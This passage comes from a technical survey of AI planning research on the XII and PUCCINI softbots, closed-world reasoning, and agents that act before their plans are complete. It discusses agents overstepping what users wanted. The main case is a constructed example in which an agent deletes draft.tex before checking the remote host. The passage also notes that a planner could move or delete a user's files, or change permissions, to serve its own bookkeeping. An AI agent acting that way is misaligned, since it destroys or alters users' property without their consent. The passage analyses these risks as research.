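A step such as `cd` or `chmod` has its own preconditions, and the planner may have to add more steps to meet them. Golden and colleagues point out that preparing a sensing action can require arbitrary planning, so there is no upper limit on the work needed for one observation. The LS operator also does not limit how much the agent may change to make that observation, since a "satisfy" precondition permits the agent to change permissions as freely as it changes directories.

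The last two lines connect the operator to Unix, and the planner cannot check them. Without the `-a` option, `ls` leaves out files whose names begin with a dot. If a programmer had written plain `ls` in the interface and kept the same effects, XII would have recorded an incomplete listing as complete, and the agent would have skipped the hidden files without an error message.

### How XII records complete information

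XII keeps its information in two databases. DM, its model of the world, holds individual facts such as "paper.tex is in /tex". DC holds statements about where DM is complete. After the agent runs `ls -a` in /tex and finds paper.tex and proofs.tex, XII adds those two facts to DM. It also adds the formula LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex)) to DC, which means that DM lists every file *f* in /tex.

In general, let Φ be a statement with variables in it, and let *θ* be a substitution that replaces the variables with actual objects. LCW(Φ) means that, for every *θ*,

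if Φ*θ* is true in the world, then Φ*θ* is in DM.

Φ can combine several conditions. For example, LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex) ∧ length(*f*, *l*)) means that DM contains every file in /tex together with its length. The agent can know this without knowing the length of any file elsewhere.

To find out whether a file called foo is in /tex, XII first checks DM. If DM records the answer as true or false, XII returns it. If DM has no entry, XII checks whether LCW(parent.dir(*f*, /tex)) follows from DC. If it does, DM lists every file in /tex, so foo is not there and XII returns "false". Otherwise it returns "unknown". A single formula in DC therefore replaces an endless list of facts about files that are not in /tex.

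XII automatically adds the LCW formulas to each operator, using two patterns. If an operator observes something about every file in a directory, as LS does, the result is complete for that directory. If a property can have only one value, a single observation gives complete information about it. For example, each file has exactly one word count, so the agent needs to run `wc paper.tex` only once to have complete information about that file's word count.

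The same idea applies outside Unix. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* describes an uncrewed aircraft that can treat its list of cars as complete for the area its camera is focused on, while cars elsewhere remain unknown. The paper starts from XII's method and describes it as sound but incomplete, meaning that it never draws a false conclusion from correct records but sometimes misses one they support.

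When a softbot misses a conclusion, it usually runs an unnecessary command, which is less serious than treating an existing file as absent. Missed conclusions also seem to have been rare. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) reports that the method made over 99% of the desired inferences and took about two milliseconds for each.

### How moving or compressing a file affects LCW

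Sensing can only add to DC, but an action that changes the world may also make an entry in DC untrue. Suppose the agent has run `ls -la`, which lists every file in /papers with its length, and XII has recorded that it has all the lengths. Later actions have different effects on this record:

| Action | Is the record of lengths still complete? |
|---|---|
| Compress a file in /papers | No, because the length of that file is now unknown |
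| Move a file into /papers | Perhaps not, because the agent may not know the length of the new file |
| Move a file out of /papers | Yes, because the agent still knows the lengths of all the files that remain |

XII also looks for these problems while planning. If a later step needs all the lengths, the planner protects the record of them with an LCW link, a causal link whose label is an LCW formula. A step threatens the link if it could run between the two steps the link connects and make the record incomplete. XII can place the threatening step before or after both of them, as in ordinary partial-order planning. If the damaging effect occurs only under certain conditions, XII can also prevent those conditions.

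Golden and colleagues add two more repairs, called shrinking and enlarging. Suppose the link protects LCW(P(*x*) ∧ Q(*x*)), and a step makes P true of a new object, foo. To shrink the LCW, the planner makes sure Q(foo) is false, so foo falls outside the set. For example, if the link covers the lengths of all PostScript files in /tex, a file in another format can move into /tex without affecting the LCW. To enlarge the LCW, the planner makes sure the agent has complete information about Q(foo). If xii.tex moves into /papers, the agent can measure the file's length to keep its record complete.

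Enlarging cannot help with `compress`, because the command loses information about an existing file rather than adding a new one. Shrinking can help, because compressing myfile.txt does not affect the lengths of the files in /papers if myfile.txt is somewhere else. Golden and colleagues describe this condition as a goal to achieve, so the planner could in principle move myfile.txt out of /papers just to keep a list of lengths complete, which would be an odd reason to move a user's file.

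An action that changes the world can also create LCW. Golden and colleagues observe that an agent that deletes all the files in /tex has complete information about the contents of /tex, whatever it knew before. They do not discuss whether XII could choose to delete files to get that information. If it could, it could meet the printing goal as written by deleting everything in /papers, which would leave no files to print. A "hands-off" goal, which UWL provides, would rule this out, but the user would have to state it.

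XII's updates account for changes that the agent makes or is told about, but not for unreported changes. If a colleague saves c.dvi in /papers just after the agent runs `ls -a`, DC still contains the formula for a complete listing, so XII wrongly concludes that c.dvi is not in /papers. Without LCW, it would have returned "unknown", and the agent might have looked again. To reduce this risk, the softbot attached expiry times to its beliefs, including those in DC, and had a way to recover from errors caused by wrong information. Golden and colleagues mention both precautions only in a footnote.

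### How XII avoids redundant sensing

An agent without LCW has trouble recognising when a search is over. Golden and colleagues give the example of a softbot that has to find an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It contacts the airline and finds no such fare. Unless it knows that the airline's list includes every Alaska flight, it must also try travel agents, which sell some of the same flights. One agency may be listed in several directories under different phone numbers, so the softbot may contact it more than once.

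File searches have the same problem. If `ls -a` does not show the file the agent wants, a planner without LCW can still treat the file's presence as unknown and plan another way to look. Each alternative has its own preconditions, which may be met in several ways, so wasted work can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Golden and colleagues considered allowing only one sensing action for each goal, but an agent that cannot meet the preconditions of one action may have a good reason to try another.

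XII instead follows a rule based on LCW. If the agent has LCW on a goal, it should not run or plan any sensing actions for that goal, or any other actions that would only prepare for them. XII applies the rule at three points:

- When the planner lists the actions that might achieve a goal, it leaves out sensing actions if it already has LCW on the goal. Golden and colleagues call this option pruning. The agent may lose the LCW later, so XII records the omission and reconsiders it if necessary.
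- XII may obtain LCW after it has made the list, either because the agent has executed something or because the planner has filled in a variable. For instance, it may have no LCW on the files in an unspecified directory *d*, but have it once the planner decides that *d* is /tex. It can then drop the sensing actions it had been considering. This is post hoc pruning.
- Just before the agent executes a sensing step, XII checks whether it has LCW on every goal that the step supports. If so, the agent skips the step and XII takes the information from DM. This is execution pruning.

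Execution pruning is the simplest of the three, but it doesn't save all the work, because the agent may already have changed directory to prepare for an `ls` by the time XII cancels it. Option pruning avoids the preparation as well, so LCW can prevent some changes to the world. For example, an agent that never plans a redundant look at an unreadable directory has no reason to change that directory's permissions.

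XII can also combine formulas. If it has a complete list of Smith's files and a complete list of the files in /tex, it can find all of Smith's files in /tex without running another command.

The rule removes only sensing actions from the planner's options, so the planner can still choose actions that change the world. Shaked and Weld give an example in their proposal for a later planner that would also use LCW. An agent that has to obtain a PDF file lists the root directory and finds a file called paper.tex and a directory called papers, but no PDF. LCW rules out listing the root directory again, but the agent could search the papers directory or create a PDF from paper.tex. They expect that their planner might prefer to create one, because that probably requires no further sensing. This may be acceptable if any PDF will do, but a user who wanted an existing document would have to state the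 request as a "find-out" goal.

### The 1994 experiment

To measure the benefit of LCW, Golden and colleagues installed XII in the Unix softbot that Etzioni and colleagues had developed. They gave it descriptions of standard Unix commands, including `ls`, `wc`, `grep` and `mv`, and connected it to a real shell, so its commands acted on actual files. The softbot worked through two sets of problems, once with LCW and once without. Some goals were simple searches, such as finding a file with more than 5,000 words that contained the string "theorem". Others were relocations, in which the softbot moved files.

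The softbot had up to 100 seconds of processor time for each problem, on a Sun SPARC-10 workstation. Of the 22 problems in one set, only 13 had a solution:

| Problem set | Version | Plans examined | Steps executed | Total processor time (seconds) | Unfinished problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | With LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 | 0 |
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | Without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 | 8 |
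| 14 problems, all solvable | With LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 | 0 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | Without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 | 1 |

Without LCW, the softbot executed about 13 times as many steps on the first set and about two and a half times as many on the second. Unsolvable problems probably account for much of the difference between the sets. Golden and colleagues report that the softbot gave up quickly on goals it could not achieve when it had LCW, but searched widely for useful information when it did not. In a typical file search without LCW, it ran 16 redundant `ls` commands and six redundant `pwd` commands, which print the name of the current directory, compared with none when it had LCW.

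The totals for the version without LCW would have been higher if the time limit had not cut off nine of its attempts. The limit also makes the processor times harder to interpret. If the 160 seconds for the second set include the full 100 seconds for the unfinished problem, the softbot without LCW spent only about 60 seconds on the other 13, compared with 94 seconds on all 14 with LCW. LCW may therefore have saved little or no processor time on the easier problems, though Golden and colleagues don't give times for individual problems.

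LCW also takes some processor time. Golden and colleagues report that keeping DC up to date added less than 15% to the time for each plan. DC stayed small, with an average of 155 formulas and a maximum of 167. XII must also consult DC as it plans. Dividing the total times by the number of plans gives about a quarter of a second per plan with LCW on both sets. Without LCW, the figure is about the same on the first set and 0.16 seconds on the second. The two versions examined different plans, so this comparison does not isolate the time LCW adds, but it suggests that LCW helped by reducing the number of plans XII examined, not the time it spent on each.

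Running fewer commands also reduces the time the user spends waiting for them to finish, which processor time doesn't include. Golden (1998), in *Leap Before You Look*, reports both processor time and total time for a later test of XII on a faster Sun workstation. The agent executed eight actions for one goal, which took 12 seconds of processor time and 44 seconds in total.

In the 1994 experiment, the size of the improvement also depended on the sequence of problems. The softbot began each experiment with both databases empty but kept its information from one problem to the next, so a listing made for one problem could save commands in several later ones. This probably helped the version with LCW more, because it could use an old listing to rule files out as well as to find them. If the softbot had started each problem with no information, or if the problems had involved unrelated directories,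 LCW would probably have saved less.

Etzioni's 1997 paper reports that LCW reduced the number of actions by a factor of one hundred. The 1994 figures range from 2.5 to 13, so the benefit varies widely. LCW helps most when the planner would otherwise search at length for something that does not exist, because it lets the planner recognise when a search is finished.

Planning was still difficult with LCW. In Golden's later test, XII solved four of the seven goals that its action library covered, and it lacked features that the other three required. The easiest of the four took 30 plans and one executed action, while the hardest took 3,619 plans, 11 executed actions and 540 seconds of processor time. Shaked and Weld later wrote that XII and its successor, PUCCINI, both needed domain-specific search rules and did not scale well.

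The experiment also provides little evidence about safety. Both versions of the softbot interleaved planning and execution, so the results show the benefit of LCW but not whether acting early helped. Golden and colleagues counted executed steps without separating those that gathered information from those that changed something. They did not record whether the softbot moved a file too early, moved the wrong one, or left changes behind when it abandoned a plan. Searches are also less risky than most file system tasks, and a softbot that moves a file by mistake can usually move it back.

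### Whether XII restricted early execution to sensing

Golden and colleagues state no rule that limited XII to sensing actions while its plan was incomplete. The softbot ran `mv` in their experiment, but they do not report whether any goals still lacked a plan at that point. Because some commands, such as `rm`, are irreversible, Golden and colleagues did not claim that XII was complete.

Golden's 1998 paper describes the main loop of PUCCINI, which he presents as a later version of XII. Unmet goals, threats and unexecuted actions all count as flaws, and on each round the program picks one kind to work on. The loop does not specify which kind comes first or distinguish an unexecuted `ls` from an unexecuted `mv`. Golden refers readers to his 1997 doctoral dissertation for details of execution. The 1994 and 1998 papers describe no restriction on which actions the agent may run early.

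Such a restriction would matter in the printing task if the user also wanted to compress draft.ps, a file in /papers. The planner can add `compress draft.ps` immediately, but it has no step for printing draft.ps until the agent has listed the directory. As with the unread note in IPEM's case, the planner finds no conflict, and the published algorithm doesn't prevent the agent from running `compress` before the listing shows that it must also print the file.

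LCW links do not prevent this mistake because they protect only information that the plan already requires. If the user had asked for the lengths of all the files in /papers, `compress` would have threatened the LCW link for those lengths, and XII could have put `compress` after the step that used them. For printing, XII needs only a complete list of the files, and compressing draft.ps does not make that list incomplete in this example. XII cannot protect the uncompressed file until the plan has a print step that requires it.

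A programmer could have used the "cause" and "observe" labels to write a rule for this case. For example, the agent could delay any change that does not help it gather information until the planner has replaced each goal about "every" file with goals about particular files. In the printing task, the agent would run `cd /papers` and `ls -a` but delay `compress`, so the planner could schedule printing before compression.

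## Irreversible commands in an unfinished plan

A planner can't backtrack over a step once the agent has executed it. Stone and Veloso point out that this threatens completeness, because a planner is guaranteed to find a plan only if it can return to every important choice.

When an executed step turns out to be a mistake, the agent has to take further steps to reverse it. In a rough comparison by Stone and Veloso, a six-step plan takes 12 units of time if the agent plans first and 9 if it acts while planning. A false start raises the number of steps to eight. The total may then be 11 units, which is still less than 12, but it may also be 14.

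These figures assume that the agent can reverse the false start. If it cannot, and no other route leads to the goal, the agent has reached a dead end. Stone and Veloso remark that planning after execution amounts to starting a new planning problem from the current state. A complete planner will solve the new problem if a solution exists, but after an irreversible command there may not be one.

### Deleting draft.tex too early

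Here is a constructed example, not a report of a real softbot's behaviour. A user tells an agent to replace draft.tex with the newest copy on a remote host. The local file is in /papers, and the shell is already there. The agent has a command called `fetch`, which copies a file from the host but refuses to overwrite a local file of the same name. The planner works backwards from the goal and adds `fetch`, whose preconditions become three open goals:

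| Open goal | How the planner can meet it |
|---|---|
| /papers contains no file called draft.tex | Run `rm draft.tex` |
| The agent has a connection to the host | Log in |
| The agent knows the path of the newest copy on the host | Log in and list the host's files |

Suppose the planner takes up the goals in this order. It adds `rm draft.tex`, draws a causal link from `rm` to `fetch`, and orders `rm` before `fetch`. `rm` requires the shell to be in /papers, and it already is, so the step is ready to run while the other two goals are still open. The agent executes it. The planner then adds the login and the listing, and the agent executes those too. The listing contains no draft.tex, so `fetch` cannot run. The planner can abandon `fetch` and look for another approach, but it cannot restore the user's deleted file.

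Completing the plan before executing any of it would not have been enough to prevent this. The finished plan would contain two chains, one from `rm` to `fetch` and the other from the login through the listing to `fetch`. Deleting a local file neither helps nor threatens a listing on another machine, so the planner would leave the two unordered, and `rm` could still run first. The order matters only if the host has no copy, and the plan does not represent that possibility.

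Listing the host's files before running `rm` would have saved the file. If the listing came back without draft.tex, the agent would stop with the local copy still in place. The transfer could still fail after the deletion, so a careful programmer would fetch the new copy under a temporary name, such as draft.new, and then run `mv draft.new draft.tex`. This replaces the old file only after the new one has arrived. Both plans have four steps, so a planner that ranks plans only by length would not favor the safer one.

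The host never had a copy, so the user's stated goal was impossible from the start and `rm` did not, strictly speaking, create a dead end. The agent destroyed something the user wanted to keep but had not mentioned, a problem that Weld and Etzioni addressed with separate safety constraints. A request that can lead to a dead end is "Update draft.tex if the host has a copy, then print it." At the start, the agent can achieve this whether or not the host has a copy. If it runs `rm` first and then finds no copy, it has nothing left to print.

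### The lady or the tiger

Because of irreversible actions such as `rm`, Golden and colleagues did not claim that XII was complete. They write that visiting one part of the search space may make a previously solvable goal unsolvable. For an ordinary planner, the order of exploration affects only how long it takes to find a plan.

They also argue that the usual definition of completeness stops making sense once a planner executes actions. They illustrate this with Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a man must open one of two doors. He wins if he finds the lady and dies if he finds the tiger. Opening the correct door is a winning plan, so by the formal definition a complete planner must return a plan that is certain to win. But the man cannot find out what is behind a door without opening it, so no planner could guarantee a win. Golden and colleagues hoped to work out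 a definition that suited such problems and to prove that XII met it.

Part of the difficulty is that "a plan exists" can mean two things. Let *b* be the agent's belief state, the set of states it might be in, and let π stand for a plan, which may include branches for different observations. The weaker meaning is

for every state *s* in *b*, there is some π that reaches the goal from *s*.

The stronger one is

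there is some π that reaches the goal from every state *s* in *b*.

The two-door example satisfies only the weaker condition, because the right plan is different in each state and the man cannot tell the states apart in time. The request to update and print draft.tex satisfies both conditions, because the agent can list the host's files first, then either replace the local file or leave it alone, and print the result.

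XII's behavior is therefore easier to defend in the story than in the `rm` case. No agent could do better than guess between the doors, but an agent that deletes draft.tex before it looks gives up a plan that was certain to work. A planner that acts could reasonably be required never to move from a belief state where some plan is certain to work to one where no plan is. XII's published algorithm does not check for this.

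Golden and colleagues concede that contingent planning "is appropriate in critical domains with irreversible actions". They rejected it for XII because planning time grows exponentially with the number of possibilities, and they wanted a complete implementation for practical problems. But the Unix shell offers both harmless searches and permanent deletions, so a designer cannot classify the whole domain as critical or not. In the draft.tex example, two branches would be enough, one for a host with a copy and one for a host without. A planner could interleave planning and execution during searches and write out branches only when it is about to delete something. It would still need to recognise which unknown facts bear on the deletion, and in an unfamiliar file system it may not have discovered them yet.

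### Observations that change the world

The draft.tex example would have ended well if the agent had looked before it deleted anything. Pryor and Collins (1996), in *Interleaving Planning and Execution*, warn that looking can do damage too. Their own planner, Cassandra, completes a contingent plan before executing any of it, which they admit is sometimes very inefficient. To open a combination safe, Cassandra needs every possible combination in advance and has to write a branch for each one. It would be simpler to plan as far as reading the combination, read it, and then plan the rest.

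Pryor and Collins considered letting Cassandra interleave planning and execution by treating "make a plan for the goal" as a decision that the agent could take during execution. This would require assuming that a plan can always be found at that point, which they call a strong assumption, though a valid one for the safe problem. In other problems, the planner might miss a conflict between an action before the observation and one after it, and so produce a worse plan. A sensing action may also change the world, so executing it before a workable plan exists could make the goal impossible to achieve.

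Opening Stockton's door is an extreme case, because the same action reveals the tiger and releases it. A less dramatic case in software is a download link that works only once. An agent that opens the link to find out what the file contains uses up the download, and if it doesn't save the file, it can't get it again. The programmer who wrote the action description may have thought of opening a link as pure observation.

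Pryor and Collins also report that IPEM, XII and the information-gathering planner Sage execute steps only when no further planning is possible. XII's published loop does not require this policy, and the policy does not determine which step a planner should run. Once the planner in the draft.tex example has done all the planning it can without the listing, both `rm` and the login are ready to run, and the policy gives no reason to choose the login over `rm`.

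### Conditions for stopping the search early

Other researchers looked for conditions under which an agent could act before its plan was complete and still be able to reach the goal. *Time-Saving Tips for Problem Solving with Incomplete Information* (Genesereth and Nourbakhsh, 1993) presents rules that let a planner stop searching before it has planned all the way to the goal, with a guarantee that it has not overlooked any important alternative. The rules are based on the idea that, if reaching the goal is all that matters, a planner can ignore one branch of its search when another offers at least as much information.

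This can work because a smaller belief state, the set of states the agent might be in, means more information. If *b*₁ is a subset of *b*₂, any plan that reaches the goal from every state in *b*₂ also reaches it from every state in *b*₁. A planner that can get to *b*₁ therefore loses nothing by ignoring *b*₂.

An observation without side effects, such as `ls`, always leaves the agent with a subset of the states it considered possible beforehand, so a plan that was certain to work before the observation is still certain to work afterwards. The planner can therefore safely pause to run the observation before the plan is complete. This argument does not apply to `rm`, because the file is missing in every state that can follow `rm draft.tex`, and none of those states was in the earlier set. It also does not apply to a download link that works only once, since opening the link changes the world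 as well as the agent's information.

The subset argument is also limited by its condition that only the goal matters, which leaves out time and money. A listing on a slow network may take so long that the agent misses a deadline, and a search of a paid database may cost more than the answer is worth.

Three years later, in *Assumptive Planning and Execution*, Nourbakhsh and Genesereth (1996) let a robot act on simplifying assumptions. They recognise that assumptions "can be tragically wrong", so they require that the robot never believe it has solved a problem when it has not, and never take a step that makes the problem unsolvable. They present an algorithm that keeps the goal reachable, specify conditions under which it is sound and complete, and report that it ran successfully on several real robots.

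For the request to update and print draft.tex, the second requirement would let the agent assume that the host has a copy and log in on that basis. The agent could not run `rm` on the same assumption, because if the host had no copy, there would be nothing left to print. To rule out `rm`, however, a planner has to examine what would happen after it if the assumption were false, so some contingent planning is still needed whenever a step might be irreversible.

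### A loop that always ends

Another formal approach guarantees that the agent will not plan and act forever. *Interleaving Execution and Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, by Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso, describes a planner for domains where actions can have unpredictable results and the agent observes only part of the state. The planner searches belief states for a strong plan, one that reaches the goal whatever happens. If the search takes too long, it may return a plan that only makes progress.

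Bertoli and colleagues call a plan progressive if every possible run of it passes through at least one belief state that the agent has not been in before. A controller executes the plan, following the branch that matches each observation and marking the belief states it passes through, and then calls the planner again.

This loop must end, because a finite domain has a finite number of belief states and each round uses up at least one of them. With *n* possible states, there are 2ⁿ − 1 belief states, one for each non-empty set of states. A room with four positions, one of the paper's domains, has 15 belief states, so a robot that starts in one of them can go through at most 14 rounds of progressive plans. The limit soon becomes too large to be useful, since ten yes/no unknowns give 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 belief states. The proof also depends on a finite list of states, which an agent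 in an unfamiliar file system does not have.

The loop ends when the agent reaches either the goal or a belief state from which no strong plan exists. Bertoli and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have caused the second outcome itself, since a series of progressive plans can lead to a dead end even if a strong plan existed at the start.

Running `rm draft.tex` is a progressive plan by this definition, because the agent has never been in a belief state where the file is missing. If the planner stops searching before it finds the strong plan, the agent may delete the file, discover that the host has no copy, and report failure. This outcome still satisfies the guarantee that the loop ends.

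When several progressive plans are available, the implementation chooses those with more observations. In this example, that preference would favour listing the host's files, but Bertoli and colleagues present it as a way to improve performance, not to avoid dead ends. They promise success only in domains where execution cannot trap the agent in a dead end, which Koenig and Simmons call safely explorable, and a file system with `rm` does not qualify.

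Bertoli and colleagues tested the planner in mazes where the robot's movements could slip, and it solved much harder problems than a planner that had to finish before the robot moved. A robot in a maze can usually walk back the way it came, so the results give little idea of how often early execution would end badly where actions are irreversible. They also note that under a looser rule, which let the planner return plans that only might reach the goal, the agent could keep trying such plans and failing forever.

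### Testing whether an action can be undone

If every action in a domain can be undone, the agent can always return to a state from which the goal was reachable. Daum, Torralba and colleagues developed an automatic test for undoability in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*. An action *a* that turns state *s* into state *s*′ is undoable in *s* if some sequence of actions leads from *s*′ back to *s*. It is undoable in general if this holds in every reachable state where *a* can run.

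Undoing an action may take several steps. In ZenoTravel, a standard test domain about aircraft, no single action reverses a flight, because flying uses fuel. The flight still counts as undoable, because the agent can refuel, fly back and refuel again.

A direct test would examine every state in which the action can run, and there are usually far too many. Daum and colleagues turn the question into a contingent planning problem instead. The initial belief state contains every state that *a* could have produced, and the goal is to return to whichever state came before. The planner has to keep track of what that earlier state was, so they add bookkeeping facts:

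- For each fact *p* that *a* does not touch, two extra facts record whether *p* was true or false before the action.
- A third, called Ok, records whether *p* now has its old value. It starts as true, and any step of the undo plan that changes *p* updates it.
- The goal requires every Ok fact to be true and the preconditions of *a* to hold again.

The old values of facts that *a* overwrites may be lost, so Daum and colleagues create a separate planning problem for every combination of those values. This makes 2ᵏ problems for *k* such facts, though they expect *k* to be small in practice. They prove that *a* can be undone in every state where it applies if and only if all of these problems have solutions.

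The undo plan sometimes needs branches, because the actions that reverse a command can depend on the state in which the agent executed it. In a satellite domain, an agent that has switched off an instrument can switch it on again, but this erases the instrument's calibration. The agent must then turn the satellite towards a calibration target and recalibrate. The turn it needs depends on where the satellite was pointing.

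Whether a file command can be undone also depends on the circumstances. After `mv draft.tex old.tex`, the agent can usually move the file back. But if /papers already contained a file called old.tex, the command overwrites it, and moving the new file back will not restore it. `mv` therefore fails a test that requires an action to be undoable in every state. Daum and colleagues also look for partial undoability, which means identifying a set of states where an action can be undone. For `mv`, these would include the states in which the new name is free. An agent could use this result to run `mv` early in some directories, but it would first need a complete listing to know that the name is free.

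Some actions, such as printing a page, can never be undone but do little harm. Daum and colleagues therefore define a weaker property, rectifiability, which requires that the agent can get back to a state where everything that was true before is true again. Extra facts, such as the existence of a printed page, are allowed. They are harmless if no goal or precondition requires a fact to be false. The draft.tex example breaks that condition, because `fetch` requires that no local file have the same name.

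In experiments, Daum and colleagues found the test feasible in many cases, though it scaled badly in some domains. One application was cloud management, where administrators work with fixed sets of operations whose side effects are hard to foresee. Adding a second database server or resizing a machine often requires a restart, which may overwrite settings that the available operations cannot restore. Daum and colleagues also cite a planner for autonomous spacecraft, described by Williams and Nayak in 1997, that was allowed to use irreversible actions only to repair failures.

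An agent with an unfinished plan could instead use an undoability test and execute early only the actions it can reverse. It could run `cd` and `compress`, which a strict rule of observing first would forbid, but it could not open a link that works only once. The test depends on accurate action descriptions and considers only the facts that appear in them. If an agent makes a private file readable and then restores its permissions, the test counts the change as undone, even if a colleague read the file in the meantime.

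### Acting early to meet a deadline

Waiting can also lead to a dead end. An agent that waits for a complete plan before acting may miss the last train. In *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution*, Elboher, Shperberg and colleagues (2021) study agents that act early for this reason. They focus on metareasoning, which here means deciding how to divide time between further planning and action. They assume that actions have predictable results, so the agent lacks only information that it could get through more computation.

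In their main example, an agent has 30 minutes to reach terminal D of an airport. It has the beginnings of two plans:

| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Planning still to do | 7 minutes | 1 or 8 minutes, equally likely |
| Steps already known | Lift (2 minutes), then a 22-minute train that leaves in 6 minutes | Phone call (2 minutes), lift (2 minutes), taxi ride (20 minutes) |
| What is left after those steps | Nothing (80%), or a 5-minute transfer from terminal A (20%) | Paying, which takes 1 or 10 minutes, equally likely |

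If the agent has to finish planning before it moves, the train will leave without it. The taxi works only if planning takes one minute and paying also takes one minute, which gives a 25% chance of success. The best policy is to work on the taxi plan for one minute. If this produces a plan that will succeed, the agent phones for a taxi. Otherwise it takes the lift and boards the train, and it finishes the train plan on the way. The probability of arriving in time is then

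0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85.

Taking the lift is risky because the agent cannot phone for a taxi from inside it. Elboher and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so in practice exact methods become too slow on large problems.

Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, built early execution into a working planner. They give the example of an autonomous car with a truck backing towards it, which should move out of the way now and plan its route later. Their planner searches forward from the current state and keeps a list of partial plans. For each one, it estimates the probability of completing the plan in time:

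*s* = Σₜ *m*(*t*) × [1 − *D*(*t* + *t*₀)].

Here *m*(*t*) is the probability that the search for this plan will take exactly *t* units of time, *t*₀ is when the search begins, and *D* is the probability that the deadline has passed by a given moment. The formula adds up the probabilities that the search finishes at each moment and the deadline has not yet passed.

Executing the first step of a partial plan gives the planner more time to complete it, because the search then has until the latest time the next step can start. But the planner must discard every partial plan that begins differently. An earlier theoretical model relied on estimates that were often too optimistic, especially early in the search. Coles and colleagues considered such estimates unacceptable for a planner that executes actions while still searching, because a poor decision about where to search wastes a little computation,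 while a wrong decision to execute an action "can frequently be fatal".

They therefore made the planner cautious. It executes a step only if

*P*(success if it executes the step now) > *P*(success if it waits) + *δ*,

where *δ* is a safety margin. They tried margins of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.025. The planner must also have explored at least ten nodes of the search tree beneath the step and have at least ten partial plans left that begin with it. If a step looks promising but the evidence is thin, the planner concentrates its search on plans that start with that step before it commits to anything. In this setting, more search plays the part that `ls` plays for a softbot, since it supplies information without changing the world.

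Coles and colleagues compared this planner with an otherwise identical one that had to complete its plan before acting. The problems came from the RoboCup Logistics League, a competition for factory robots, and involved one, two or three robots. They measured planning time by the number of nodes explored, which let them simulate faster and slower processors. On slow processors, the planner that could act early solved more problems. The advantage shrank as processor speed increased, and Coles and colleagues expect that with a fast enough processor, the planner that waits could do better, because it never commits to an inferior first step. On a second set of problems, in which a robot made deliveries in an office, nearly every version of the planner solved nearly every problem. Coles and colleagues suggest that early execution could be useful for robots in space, whose processors are at least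 ten times slower than those on Earth.

These results provide little evidence about irreversible damage. The planner starts with a complete description of the world, so it never has to discover whether a remote host holds a file. The experiments count solved and unsolved problems, so a failure counts the same whether the robot has boiled water unnecessarily or destroyed something. The margin *δ* is also the same for every action. A designer could set a larger margin for actions that fail an undoability test, but Coles and colleagues did not try this.

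Two robotics papers from 2026 pursue related ideas. Robots usually think, act and then think again, but *PACE* lets reasoning continue while an action is running. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* links the number of actions a robot commits to with the amount of computation it can spend on the next plan. A longer commitment gives the robot time to work out a better plan, but it acts on older observations in the meantime.

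## PUCCINI and acting before the outcome is known

PUCCINI, the successor to XII, could run a command without knowing whether it would have the effect the plan needed. Golden, who presented the planner at a conference in 1998, summed up this approach as "Leap before you look". PUCCINI stands for Planning with Universal quantification, Conditional effects, Causal links and INcomplete Information. It controlled the Internet Softbot and, like XII, assumed that the softbot's information was incomplete but correct.

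Golden compares the softbot's work to Pinocchio's hunt for food in Carlo Collodi's novel. Pinocchio opens drawers and looks under the bed with no guarantee of finding any. Most planners for incomplete information could not search like this, because they allowed an action only if the agent knew beforehand that it would achieve its purpose.

### Why an agent cannot always know in advance

Planning researchers call such a requirement a knowledge precondition. Moore's 1985 theory of knowledge and action contains two. The first is that the agent must have a description of the action that it can execute directly, such as "dial 31-24-15" rather than "dial the safe's combination." The second is that the agent must know the action will achieve the intended goal. Golden accepts the first, which PUCCINI's actions meet once the planner has filled in their variables, but rejects the second.

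Suppose the goal is to find out whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15. The obvious method is to dial that number and see whether the safe opens. If knowing the combination is a precondition of dialling, the agent must first find out whether 31-24-15 is correct, which was the original goal. Without that precondition, the agent can dial the number immediately. If it has no number to start from, it can try every combination until one opens the safe. Golden cites the physicist Richard Feynman's estimate that he could open a safe this way in four hours.

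File searches have the same circularity. The command `ls /papers` reports aips.tex only if the file is in /papers. A planner that has to guarantee this report must first make sure aips.tex is there. It could plan to move the file into /papers, but that makes no sense when the goal is to find the file.

The Washington programmers had tried to work within the restriction by describing one command several times. They needed at least six descriptions of `finger`, which looks up users, and these still did not cover everything it could do. The extra descriptions also gave the planner more options to search through, so the programmers added more rules to guide the search, which made the system more brittle.

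Golden and Weld (1996) had already argued in *Representing Sensing Actions* that designers should stop writing knowledge preconditions into actions. The argument applies to what Golden calls knowledge-free Markov domains, where an action's effects depend only on the state of the world when the agent executes it. Most simple software fits. For example, `finger` returns the same output whatever the softbot knows. An abstract action such as "book the cheapest flight" does not fit, because it outlines a longer plan that the agent needs certain facts to carry out.

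PUCCINI's action language, SADL (Sensory Action Description Language), omits knowledge preconditions. It keeps UWL's "cause" and "observe" labels and adds "initially" goals, which require the agent to find out what was true when the user made the request. The agent may change that fact after learning it, so a user can ask it to find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it kr.tex. A user can also ask the agent to restore whatever it changes. The agent could then make a directory readable in order to list it, as long as it reset the permissions before finishing.

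### Conditions on an action and conditions on its effects

SADL separates the conditions for running a command from the conditions for getting a particular result. A primary precondition must hold before the agent can execute the action at all. For example, `finger` and `ls` both require the softbot to be using the C shell. A secondary precondition belongs to a single effect and determines whether that effect will occur:

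| Command | Effect that a plan might need | Secondary precondition of that effect |
|---|---|---|
| `finger map` | The agent learns a user's names and userid | The user's first name, last name or userid is "map" |
| `ls /papers` | The agent learns where aips.tex is | aips.tex is in /papers |
| `compress /papers/*` | aips.tex is compressed | aips.tex is in /papers |
| `lpr` | A print job exists | The job reaches the print queue |

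The planner must achieve the primary preconditions before the agent runs the command, but it can choose how to handle the secondary ones. Suppose the softbot wants to compress aips.tex and the planner picks `compress /papers/*`, which compresses every file in the directory. The softbot can run `ls /papers` first to see whether aips.tex is there. If it knows the file is somewhere else, it can move the file into /papers. It can also assume the file is already there, run `compress`, and check afterwards.

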